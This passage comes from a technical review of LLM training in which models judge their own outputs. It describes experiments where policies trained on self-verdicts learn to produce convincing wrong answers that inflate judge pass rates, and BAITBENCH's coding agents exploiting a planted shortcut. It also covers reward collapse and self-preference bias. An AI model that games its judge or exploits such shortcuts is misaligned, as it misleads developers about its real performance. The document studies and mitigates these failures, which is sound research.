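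When the checker gave a numerical score instead, the judge's rate of yes verdicts stayed about the same and its accuracy rose by 6.3 percentage points over the same steps. Liu and colleagues don't claim that this prevents every shortcut. An agent might have a similar problem if it uses the same words to report that a task is complete and to pass a run, because training that makes the report more likely could also make the passing verdict more likely.

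The researchers also compared the synchronised checker with one frozen at the start and with a separate 27-billion-parameter model. They used each to train a judge based on Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model. The table gives the results at a selected checkpoint and at the end of training. The first column shows accuracy on a human-verified set of hard rules. The others show results on benchmarks outside the training data: medical answers (HealthBench), choosing the better of two answers (RubricBench) and correlation with human ratings of summaries (CheckEval).

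| Checker | Hard rules | HealthBench | RubricBench | CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60.8% | 82.5% | 76.0% | 0.422 |
| Synchronised, selected | 73.7% | 85.9% | 79.1% | 0.441 |
| Synchronised, end | 75.9% | 82.9% | 77.8% | 0.345 |
| Frozen, selected | 62.7% | 85.0% | 76.5% | 0.442 |
| Frozen, end | 61.3% | 76.0% | 77.8% | 0.454 |
| Separate 27B, selected | 73.1% | 79.8% | 79.9% | 0.471 |
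| Separate 27B, end | 72.4% | 79.7% | 79.4% | 0.459 |

The synchronised checker did much better than the frozen one on the hard rules, which supports the idea that judging can improve along with the model, at least for a while. The comparison with a separate checker is more mixed, although Liu and colleagues conclude that the synchronised one is better. The separate checker led to slightly better scores on RubricBench and CheckEval, and a clearly worse one on HealthBench. Results with the separate checker also changed little between the selected checkpoint and the end of training.

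By the end of training, the synchronised judge was still improving on the hard rules, but its correlation with human ratings of summaries had fallen below its starting value. Its accuracy on the full set of rules for similar prompts rose from 92.1% to 95.3%, then dropped to 89.7%. A developer who tracked only the hard rules would have kept training and ended up with a worse judge for most other purposes. The decline was milder for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose RubricBench score kept rising after the selected checkpoint.

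To decide when to stop, Liu and colleagues used an index that combines the accuracy of the judge, A, with the average error of the checker, e, as a fraction of its 0–4 scale:

V = (A + 2(1 − e)) / 3

Training uses the difference between two marks, so if the checker can get each mark wrong by e, the difference can be wrong by up to 2e. The index peaked at 0.742 near step 130. With the judge's accuracy at 73.7%, this implies that e was about 0.26, so even the best checker was off by about one mark out of four on average. The judge learned from these marks anyway, which fits the first section's point that a noisy reward can move training in the right direction.

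The stopping index relies on human-verified answers for 100 prompts. No human label entered the reward, so the training loop was unanchored, but people supplied the information that showed when to end it. For a developer this may be a good bargain, since 100 checked prompts cost far less than labels for a whole training set. It does mean that the result isn't evidence for leaving a self-judging loop to run by itself. (In mathematics, training on a model's own verdicts can collapse altogether, as the next section describes.)

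Liu and colleagues also tested whether the better judge helped in training. They had the original and improved judges label pairs of answers, then used each set of labels to train a 27-billion-parameter model with DPO. Training on the improved judge's labels raised the model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 80.9 to 81.5, while training on the original judge's labels lowered it to 79.0. On two tests of following guidelines and procedures, the improved judge's labels added 1.6 and 2.4 points, and the original judge's labels added less than one point on each. These gains are small, but they suggest that better judging can improve performance on the task.

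### Self-critique on top of a checked answer

AudioRSI is an anchored loop. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to answer multiple-choice questions about audio recordings, using a known correct answer for every question. The model writes eight attempts, each with its reasoning and an answer. A copy of the model then listens to the recording and compares the attempts in pairs. An attempt gets 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and its score is the average over its seven comparisons. An attempt with five wins, one tie and one loss scores 5.5 / 7 ≈ 0.79. The researchers add this score to a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a separate reward for using the right format.

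With this sum, a correct attempt in the right format gets between 1 and 2 points, and a wrong one in the right format gets between 0 and 1. The critic can therefore favour some correct attempts over others, but the anchor prevents it from ranking a wrong attempt above a correct one, though the two can tie.

The known answer doesn't limit the critic's influence if all eight answers are wrong. Checking the answers would then give no training signal on its own. With self-critique, the average is 0.5 (provided the critic gives the same verdict whichever attempt comes first), so an attempt that wins every comparison gets an advantage of +0.5. A correct answer would get the same advantage in a group where half the answers were correct and the critic had no preference. The critic therefore has the most influence on the hardest questions, where it may be least able to tell good reasoning from bad.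 This isn't necessarily harmful, since a wrong answer can contain mostly sound reasoning.

Fan and colleagues replace the critic with the current policy every 200 steps if the policy's answers haven't become less accurate on a batch of training questions. They avoid updating it at every step because a constantly changing standard could make training unstable. The check measures how well the policy answers, not how well it judges, so using the check relies on their premise that a better reasoner is also a better judge. A small double-blind comparison with human labels gives that premise some support.

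On MMAU test-mini, a benchmark of audio understanding, AudioRSI scored 76.1%. Ke-Omni-R, trained from the same base model on the same questions but without self-critique, scored 74.6% in the same evaluation. AudioRSI's lead was 3.1 points on the MMAR benchmark and only 0.4 points on MMSU.

The MMSU score also combines reasoning questions, on which AudioRSI did better than Ke-Omni-R (80.5% against 78.1%), with questions about perceiving the sound, on which it did worse (45.6% against 47.1%). Fan and colleagues argue that a critic with access to the recording can reject reasoning that mentions sounds not in it. That should help, and it is an advantage over the UI-TARS-2 judge, which saw only the last five screenshots of a run. But on this benchmark, the benefit appeared only in reasoning.

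The comparison between critics is better evidence on whether judging keeps up. Accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks levelled off during training with a frozen external judge, and was higher with the refreshed critic at every checkpoint in the second half. The two judges differ both in where they come from and in whether they are updated, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. Fan and colleagues also found that refreshing their own critic too rarely lost most of the gain, which is more direct evidence that the updates matter.

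### When the criteria fall behind the agent

A judge's criteria can also become outdated. For example, once K2 has stopped opening its answers with praise, the rule against doing so provides no training signal because every answer passes. Meanwhile, K2 may have picked up a bad habit that no rule covers.

*When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan et al., 2026) addresses this problem by improving the model's *harness* rather than changing its weights. The harness is the prompts, tools, memory and control code through which a model works as an agent. In each round, the agent attempts a set of tasks, and the same model finds patterns in the failures and writes criteria based on them. It then judges whether each run satisfied or violated each criterion, without seeing whether the run succeeded.

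The system compares those judgments with the real outcomes only afterwards. It prioritizes criteria that separate successful runs from failed ones and sets aside those whose failures no longer occur. This bases the criteria on the agent's actual results, which are available here because every task has its own evaluator. The system then changes the harness to address the highest-ranked weaknesses and keeps a change only if it raises the score on separate validation tasks by more than a set amount.

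On new tasks, the agent's average score with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rose from 44.2% to 53.7%, compared with 49.2% for the best competing method. With GLM-4.7-Flash, a weaker model on these tasks, the score rose from 24.5% to 38.0%, compared with 32.7%. The lead over the best competitor was larger on new tasks than on those used for improvement (4.5 against 1.7 points with Qwen, and 5.3 against 2.7 with GLM), so the changing criteria don't seem to have merely fitted the harness to familiar tasks. But the competing methods differ in more than their criteria, so these margins can't be attributed entirely to keeping the rubric up to date.

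A developer who trains a model to judge itself could probably adapt this method with fairly little extra work. Even if a program can check the outcomes of only a small share of the tasks, the developer could use those tasks to find out which criteria still separate successes from failures. Criteria that apply only to the uncheckable tasks would still need human labels.

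## A controlled test in mathematics: training on one's own verdicts

ByteDance, Moonshot and DeepSeek used self-judging on tasks without an answer key, so they couldn't compare every verdict with the truth. Mathematics problems do have an answer key. A researcher can hide it from the model, train the model on its own verdicts, and then use the key to measure how far those verdicts have drifted from the truth. Zhou did this with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and each round of training worked as follows:

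1. The model answers each of 128 training questions four times, giving a short trace of its working and a final number.
2. The same model reads each attempt, with no correct answer to compare it with, and scores it from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more counts as acceptance.
3. When a question has both accepted and rejected attempts, Zhou pairs an accepted one with a rejected one.
4. DPO, the method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, makes the model favour the accepted attempt.

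After two rounds, a program checked the model's answers to 1,319 test questions against the correct numbers. The results were not used in training or given to the policy or the judge.

DPO doesn't need an advantage or a value function. For each pair, it minimises

−log σ(β × [log(p_new / p_old) for the accepted attempt − log(p_new / p_old) for the rejected attempt])

Here p_old is an attempt's probability under a fixed copy of the starting model, and p_new is its probability under the model being trained. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β (0.1 in this experiment) controls how close training keeps the model to the starting copy. The loss falls when the accepted attempt becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. As with Kimi K2's rankings, the accepted attempt can still be wrong.

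To make the problems hard for the policy, Qwen3-4B, Zhou turned off its thinking mode and asked for a brief structured record of the trace and final answer. The model solves about 93% of the problems when it can reason first, but it solved only about 21% in this setup, which left many wrong answers that training could make more convincing.

### The pass rate rises and accuracy doesn't

Training raised the judge's pass rate from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs with different random seeds. Accuracy barely changed, going from 20.9% to 20.2%. A developer who saw only the pass rate would think the model answered nearly every question correctly, although about 80% of its answers were wrong.

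The judge's error rates help explain why accuracy didn't change. Before training, it accepted about 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. Because most answers were wrong, only about 28% of the ones it accepted were correct, and nearly all the ones it rejected were wrong. Most training pairs therefore probably contained two wrong answers, and the model learned to write more answers like the one the judge rated higher.

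The pass rate could also have risen because the judge became more lenient. To test this, Zhou had the original model judge wrong answers from before and after training, using 128 of the test questions. The share it accepted rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers had become more convincing. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were tidy solutions with bad arithmetic. They were shorter on average than before, which rules out padding as the explanation. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from a similar experiment. A model correctly works out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but adds these up to 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepts the answer.

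On the full test set, this share rose to 91% and discrimination fell from 0.31 to 0.06, even in the run where Zhou found the mildest effect. Purely random errors would have left the share unchanged.

Zhou also ran a control that kept the algorithm and data but rewarded answers for matching the correct number. In this run, the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, and accuracy rose by about three points. In the matching run with the judge's reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. The inflation was therefore caused by the judge's verdicts, not by DPO alone. But the control also limits what we can conclude from the flat accuracy. Even a perfect reward added only about three points, so this setup gave the model little chance to improve, and a noisy but useful reward might have added too little to detect.

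The result also varies between runs. When Zhou used Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two runs, the pass rate fell slightly and the judge didn't accept more wrong answers. Whether a model finds the judge's weaknesses within two rounds seems to depend partly on chance.

### How large the gap can become

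The first section gave the pass rate as s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR, where s is the true success rate. Subtracting s gives the amount by which the judge overrates the policy:

gap = (1 − s) × FPR − s × (1 − TPR)

The first term is the share of all attempts that fail but pass the judge, and the second is the share that succeed but don't pass. The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything. FPR and TPR are then both 1, which leaves

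gap ≤ 1 − s

So if an agent succeeds in 40% of its attempts, its judge can overrate it by at most 60 percentage points. Zhou compares this ceiling with the gap after training in several settings:

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 93% |
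| Qwen3-4B, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the judge's pass rate was slightly below the model's accuracy, so the judge wrongly rejected more answers than it wrongly accepted.

A small gap doesn't mean that the judge is good. With reasoning allowed, it still accepted over half of the wrong answers after training, but there weren't many of them. (This row comes from a single run on a harder variant of GSM8K.)

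If s is the current accuracy, the bound can't be falsified, because it follows from the fact that no pass rate can exceed 100%. Zhou's claim that it is falsifiable holds only if s is the accuracy before training, and the bound then assumes that training doesn't make the model worse. In one of Wang's experiments, accuracy dropped from 33% to 2% while a separate judge came to accept every answer. The gap reached about 98 points, although the bound based on starting accuracy was 67. Developers can therefore use that bound as a rough guide, but not as the worst case.

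Zhou also suggests estimating the danger before training by multiplying the starting FPR by the error rate. For Qwen3-4B this gives 0.651 × 0.791 ≈ 0.51. Llama-3.1-8B, a stricter judge of its own answers with an FPR of 0.13, showed a weaker effect, consistent with its lower score. But judges that started strict didn't always stay strict. On the 128-question set, the original Qwen3-8B accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 93% afterwards. Its share went from the lowest to the highest among the three larger Qwen models Zhou tested this way. Egashira and colleagues likewise found that a judge's starting error rate didn't predict how badly training would end.

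### The same problems with reasoning allowed

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, got a very different result at first. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K using its own verdicts, but they started from the base version and let it write out a full solution. The model then judged whether the answer was correct, using its current weights, and the reward was the log-probability of "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% in a short training run, closely tracking that of a model trained with the correct answers. Using a frozen copy of the model as the judge worked about as well.

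The 1 − s ceiling implies that a model starting at 30% is highly vulnerable to reward hacking, yet this one improved greatly. The most likely reason is that it could already solve many of the problems by working through them, so training had good solutions to reinforce. Some of the gain may also have come from learning to put the final answer where the checking program looked for it. The policy in Zhou's experiment couldn't reason at length, so making wrong answers more convincing was probably easier than finding right ones.

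When Rentschler and Roberts kept training long after accuracy had levelled off, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with empty assertions that the answer had to be correct, or repeated the final answer over and over. Stopping early based on checked answers, as in RECURSE, would have avoided the collapse.

Rentschler and Roberts found that accuracy remained stable under long training when they included the right answer in 10% of the judge's prompts, and declined only slightly with 1%. A very small number of labels thus anchored the self-judging loop, in the previous section's sense. For agents, this suggests mixing in some tasks that a program can check, though nobody has established that 1% would be enough outside grade-school mathematics.

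### Other judges accept the same errors

If the policy had merely learned the quirks of its own judge, a different model should catch the errors. Zhou gave the answers to other judges without any further training. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each accepted in the run with the mildest effect:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own model) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
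| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, including models that had no part in it. The increase was smallest for Llama, but its discrimination still dropped from 0.27 to 0.08 because it also accepted fewer correct answers.

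The panel accepted an answer only if all three members did, which is the strictest way to combine their verdicts. It still passed 55% of the wrong answers in this run and 65% on average over three runs. If the members' mistakes had been independent, the panel would have passed about 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 ≈ 47%. Adding the other two judges made the panel hardly stricter than Llama alone.

Zhou's explanation is that judges without a reference all respond to how plausible an answer looks, so if training makes wrong answers more plausible, every judge becomes more likely to accept them. Requiring a majority or unanimous vote doesn't help much, because all the votes shift toward acceptance. Of 255 wrong answers that the whole panel accepted only after training, 117 replaced answers that no member had accepted before.

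The panel did even worse as the training reward. The share of the policy's wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, with no change in accuracy. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. A policy trained to produce answers that three judges all accept seems to learn errors that other judges accept too.

A single judge from another model family did help somewhat. When Llama judged the Qwen policy during training, the gap reached 0.40, compared with 0.61 for self-judging on the same 128 questions. A gap of 0.40 is still large, but the difference is some evidence that a policy can exploit its own judgment more easily than another model's.

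Judges can share unjustified doubts as well as unjustified confidence. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When they made judges from four laboratories strict, the judges tended to reject the same correct answers, especially the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers about such capitals. The two models trained on the vote's verdicts then refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals of former states that they had known, on questions outside the training set.

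But in the same experiments, wrongly accepted answers barely affected new questions. A judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on the training questions, but only 3 points more often on new ones. Zhou's convincing errors did carry over to new questions, perhaps because the tasks were different. A false fact about one city is no use for a question about another, whereas a model can write a tidy solution with a wrong sum for almost any word problem. Yue and Vance also found that a judge's preferences about the form of an answer, such as its length, carried over easily. An agent's habit of declaring success without checking the page is probably closer to a matter of form than to a false fact, so it could carry over widely too.

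Asking the judge to compare two solutions isn't a reliable fix either. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the policy exploited the judge more quickly when the judge chose between two solutions than when it assessed a single one. This is a concern for Kimi K2's pairwise rankings, although Moonshot used them on different kinds of task.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's judge could have solved most of these problems, yet it kept accepting wrong answers to them. The remedy was to require the judge to write "My answer:" followed by its own number before looking for a match with the policy's answer, and to accept an attempt only if the two numbers matched. Qwen3-4B then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers on the 128-question set (about one answer), compared with 71.9% under a prompt that told it to recompute the solution and reject when uncertain. The judge could see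 the policy's answer in both cases.

Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well. On the full test set, this judge accepted 97% of correct answers and about 1% of wrong ones, giving a discrimination of 0.96.

The method works because of what has to happen for a wrong answer to pass. The judge must make a mistake of its own, and it must arrive at the same wrong number. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate:

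FPR ≤ 1 − (the judge's accuracy on problems the policy got wrong)

If the judge solves 93% of those problems, it can accept at most 7% of the wrong answers. The actual figure was much lower because two mistaken solutions to a word problem usually end in different numbers. A judge that can only answer yes or no would lose this protection, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same.

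The bound also tests whether a judge is working independently. The judge with the recompute prompt was at 71.9%, far above the 7% ceiling, so it can't have been solving each problem by itself and then comparing the results. Zhou concludes that seeing the policy's answer swayed it.

Another possible explanation is that the ordinary judge didn't work through the problem at all. Its prompt already included an instruction to solve the problem independently, but it had only 256 tokens for its whole response. The judge that answered first got 97% of its own answers right, which Qwen3-4B can't do without reasoning, as its 21% accuracy as a policy shows. Zhou doesn't state whether the recompute judge had the same token limit. If its limit was higher, some of the improvement came from extra reasoning and not from the order of the steps. A comparison with equal token budgets would settle this. The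 practical advice for developers would be much the same, because the judge has to solve the problem either way.

Zhou also trained the policy with rewards from the judge that solved problems without access to the policy's answer. This judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs, so training had no false acceptances to amplify. The method prevented reward hacking in this experiment, but the policy's accuracy stayed essentially flat. Accuracy was also nearly flat when Zhou rewarded exact matches.

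The low false-positive rate may depend on Zhou's decision to suppress the policy's reasoning. The policy failed mostly because it couldn't think first. The judge could, so it found most of the failed problems easy. With ordinary self-judging, both would have similar abilities and would struggle with the same problems. Suppose each solves 80% overall, but the judge solves only 30% of the problems that the policy gets wrong. Its false-positive rate could then be as high as 70%, not 20%. Zhou acknowledges that correlated errors would weaken the protection. The Gemma runs don't test this either, because the judge that answered first was a separate model, Qwen3-4B.

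A model can also choose which answers to reward before training begins. Yue and Vance had an untrained model answer each question many times, then rewarded it during training for giving its most common answer, or for saying "I don't know" where its answers disagreed. On new questions, this scored within 0.2 points out of 100, on average, of training with the answer key. The policy can't earn this reward through persuasive wording, since nothing judges the wording of its answer. But if the untrained model usually gets a question wrong, the reward reinforces the mistake. Training with the answer key didn't add much knowledge in these experiments either, and mostly taught the models when to abstain.

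### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Answering first doesn't help a judge that can't solve the task. Zhou found this on programming problems, without training a policy. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, a judge chose among them, and hidden tests determined whether they worked. When Qwen3-1.7B was also the judge, the share of chosen programs it judged correct was 59 percentage points higher than the share that passed the tests. Having it solve each problem first increased this gap to 64 points, because most of its own solutions were wrong. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, solving the problem first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points.

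*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) shows, with much stronger models, that a judge's size doesn't reliably predict whether it can solve a particular task. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote small Python functions, Claude Opus 4.8 judged them, and a search repeatedly kept the best-scoring ones. One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. With an ordinary judging prompt, 90 of 96 candidates in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored well but failed hidden tests. They merged intervals that don't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4, and the judge praised the line that caused the error.

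When the judge had to solve the task first, no bad candidates with good scores remained in either run. On another task, reading durations written as text, the same change raised the number of such candidates from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted badly formed durations, and in one run the candidates eventually passed exactly the same share of hidden tests as that solution.

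Gozel suggests having the judge solve a sample of tasks before relying on it, a check that cost pennies here. Opus 4.8 failed the duration task in all three attempts. It solved the interval task only once in three attempts, yet the method still worked there, so luck may have played a part. The judge solved each task once and used that solution for every candidate, which saves effort, but one bad attempt can spoil a whole run. The evidence is also limited to four small tasks, two of which gave the search no errors to exploit. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated judges.

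An earlier test without training suggests the same thing. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models judge others' work using their own answers as a reference. On a broad set of exam questions, this beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for models that could answer more than about half of the questions themselves. The researchers warn that the threshold will vary between tasks.

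### What an agent's judge could commit to

All of this evidence comes from short problems, and Zhou's training runs used models of at most 14 billion parameters. Zhou worked alone and trained only with DPO, although Wang saw a similar pattern with GRPO, in which judges accepted more answers while accuracy on new problems stayed flat or fell. The findings are hardest to extend from numerical answers to agents' trajectories. When an agent is asked to turn off a newsletter, its final message is "done" whether or not it pressed "Save", so the judge has no answer to match.

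The judge could instead commit to a list of conditions before it reads the trajectory. For the newsletter task, the list might require that the newsletter box is empty, the order-confirmation box is still ticked, and both stay that way after the page reloads. Zhou mentions rubrics and executable tests as possible commitments for open-ended work but didn't try them. Committing first would at least stop the judge from changing its criteria to fit what the agent did.

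It wouldn't give the same protection as matching two numbers, because the judge still has to look at a screenshot and decide whether it meets each condition, and a confident account from the agent could influence that decision. The list can also be incomplete. If the model doesn't know that the site has a "Save" button, it may neither save its work nor list saving as a condition. Every unsaved run would then pass, much as badly formed durations did in Gozel's experiment.

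The judge could also attempt the task itself and compare the two results. This could work for questions with one right answer, such as which used car has the lowest mileage, provided the website doesn't change between the two attempts. Most tasks that change something on a website would need a separate account or copy of the site, and many have more than one acceptable result. For example, if a user wants a table for Friday evening, bookings for seven and eight o'clock could both be correct.

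Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how a reference can mislead a judge in such cases. A correct reference answer helped judges on questions with only one right answer. But when judges looked for errors in news summaries, adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of the precision they had gained from seeing the original article. The judge's own run could mislead it in the same way, by making any other route to the goal look like a mistake.

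A written list of conditions therefore seems better for most agent tasks. A developer could test the model's conditions on tasks that a program can already check, as with the criteria of Chen and colleagues.

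## Favouring one's own answers: which biases survive into the update

A judge can apply even a fixed list of conditions more generously to some answers than to others. Several studies have found that language models show *self-preference*, a tendency to rate their own output higher than other judges rate it. These studies compare how a model treats its own answers and other models' answers, but in self-judged training every attempt usually comes from the same policy. A bonus that all the attempts share can't favour one over another, so much of the measured bias doesn't affect the policy's update. Biases that favour some of the policy's attempts over others are more dangerous.

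### How strongly models favour their own answers

A model that prefers its own answer to another model's may be biased, or its answer may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by comparing each judge's verdicts with "gold" judgments, the pooled verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The study used 500 examples from each of three datasets: general instructions, translations from German and factual questions. Each judge chose between its own answer and another model's, with the two shown in both orders. Its self-preference was the share of comparisons its answers won under its own verdicts, minus the share they won under the gold judgments.

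This correction can reverse the conclusion. Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B, giving them a win rate of 52.3% when the gold judges gave them 54.5%. Without the gold judges, Qwen would have seemed to favour itself, because Llama gave Qwen's answers only 50.0%. The gold judges are also fallible, and on 100 instructions they agreed with human annotators 74% of the time.

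Among Qwen2.5 models, measured self-preference fell from 41.7 percentage points at 0.5 billion parameters to 2.1 points at 14 billion. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but some of this drop may reflect better judging. Each model judged its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B, which were presumably far better than the smallest model's. A judge choosing at random would pick its own answers 50% of the time. If the gold judges picked those answers 8% of the time, random choice would look like a self-preference of 42 points.

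*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered the same 100 prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average marks differed by no more than 0.25. The researchers measured how often a model chose its own answer from such a pair regardless of which answer came first, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer regardless of order when neither was its own.

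Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, for a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3%, compared with a baseline of 42.2%, for a bias of −0.229. Bias also differed between models from the same developer. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a bias of +0.226, while the earlier DeepSeek-V3-0324 was almost neutral at +0.024, so a developer can't assume that a new model has the same bias as its predecessor.

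Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by having the judge pick the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority verdict. This cut the bias by an average of 31.5% in the four models that favoured their own answers most, although much of that came from a 69.9% drop for LongCat. Having the judge explain its reasoning before the verdict did not work as well, and sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

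Hiding who wrote each answer doesn't stop a model from favouring its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the names hidden and the order shuffled. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges placed it. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 positions (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 positions (GPT-5.6 Sol).

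When the researchers revealed the names on 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. The judges were probably responding to features such as style and formatting, which are visible even without a name. The bias also appeared in 200 simulated consultations, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions. The study covers 13,760 judgments.

The figure of 1.22 is probably a little higher than the number of positions by which each judge raises its own answer. When a judge moves its own answer up one position, the other seven answers move down by an average of a seventh of a position. The other judges therefore rank each answer lower partly because they are promoting their own. If all eight judges were equally biased, the measured 1.22 would correspond to a shift of about 1.07. The other judges' rankings also aren't an independent measure of medical quality, and the physicians' review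 was still incomplete.

A judge's rankings can also show self-preference when its absolute scores do not. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. Terra apparently gave lower scores than the other judges in general, but marked its own answers down less. In self-judged training with a fixed pass mark, the generally low scoring could matter more than the self-preference.

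*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) found much less sign of favouritism. The researchers gave seven coding agents machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the score on public test data but not on hidden data. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then judged whether each run had exploited the shortcut. Both models were also among the agents, so the researchers could check whether a judge was more lenient towards its own family. They used agents from neither family to correct for one judge being stricter overall.

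The same-family effect was −0.82 percentage points for the Claude judge and +2.51 for the GPT judge, and neither was clearly different from zero. GLM-5.2, a model from outside both families, also judged all 1,258 runs. It flagged reward hacking in 59.5% of them, close to the original judges' average of 57.1%.

The results most likely differ from the medical study's because of the evidence the judges saw. Prasad and colleagues showed the judges each run's score on the hidden data, which usually dropped sharply if the agent had used the shortcut. A doctor's question comes with no such score, so a judge has more room to rely on taste. The studies also differ in that one used rankings and the other yes-or-no verdicts. Still, showing an agent's judge a screenshot of the saved setting probably limits self-preference more than hiding the model's name.

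### Why a shared bonus cancels

Suppose a judge adds the same bonus, b, to everything the policy writes. If q is the score an attempt would have received without the bonus, its reward is r = q + b. GRPO subtracts the average of the group, and the average has risen by b too:

r − r̄ = (q + b) − (q̄ + b) = q − q̄

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the standard deviation either, so each attempt gets the same advantage it would have received from a judge without self-preference. This holds however much the model favours its own work over others', so the bias doesn't make training worse.

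A shared bonus also cancels out in Kimi K2's update. With PPO, which UI-TARS-2 used, the cancellation takes longer. The value function initially predicts too low a reward, so every action gets some undeserved credit until the value function learns to predict the bonus. Zhou's DPO runs paired two attempts by the same policy, so a shared bonus couldn't change which one had the higher score, though it could affect which attempts passed.

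The argument depends on all the attempts coming from the policy. If a developer adds a stronger model's demonstrations to the group, a self-preferring judge may rank the policy's own poor attempts above them, which could defeat the purpose of including them. A bonus also matters if the developer keeps every run above a fixed score for supervised training, because more bad runs will then exceed that score.

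### When pass-or-fail verdicts stop teaching

The cancellation also fails when the judge must give a pass or fail instead of a score. If it passes anything it would score above 0.5, a uniform bonus of 0.2 makes it pass every failed run that it would otherwise have scored between 0.3 and 0.5. This raises the false-positive rate, and subtracting the group average can't undo that.

Consider a group of eight attempts of which three succeeded, and a judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.25. The judge passes all eight only if it accepts the three successes and all five failures. If its errors are independent, the probability is

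0.95³ × 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.0008

or less than 0.1%. Now suppose self-preference raises the TPR to 0.99 and the FPR to 0.85. The probability becomes

0.99³ × 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.43

In about 43% of such groups, the judge now passes all eight attempts, so the policy learns nothing from them.

Errors often aren't independent, which makes the problem worse. If the five failures all have the same fault, such as an unsaved setting, the judge might accept or reject them together. The chance that all eight pass would then be about 21% with the stricter judge and 82% with the lenient one.

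The lenient judge still provides some useful signal. If its errors are independent, it rejects exactly one of the eight attempts in another 39% of groups, and that attempt is nearly always a failure. GRPO gives the rejected attempt an advantage of −2.65 and each of the other seven +0.38, so training strongly discourages one failure but slightly reinforces the other four.

Unanimous passes can become more common as training proceeds. At the 93.8% pass rate that Zhou's judge reached, at least three quarters of groups of four would pass unanimously.

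A developer can reduce the problem by asking for graded scores or rankings. Graded scores preserve differences between attempts unless the scores cluster near the top of the scale. A ranking always separates the attempts, but it rewards the best one even when all of them failed.

### Biases that differ between attempts

Suppose the judge gives each attempt its own bonus, d, on top of the shared one. Subtracting the average leaves

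r − r̄ = (q − q̄) + (d − d̄)

The first term rewards quality and the second rewards whatever the judge favours. Training makes an attempt with an above-average bonus more probable even if its quality is only average. The error is systematic, so it doesn't average out.

Self-preference could return as a preference for the policy's usual style. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same lively style, the measured self-preference of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, which suggests that much of the preference is for style. The policy's own attempts differ in how closely they follow its usual style, and a judge biased towards that style would favour the most typical ones.

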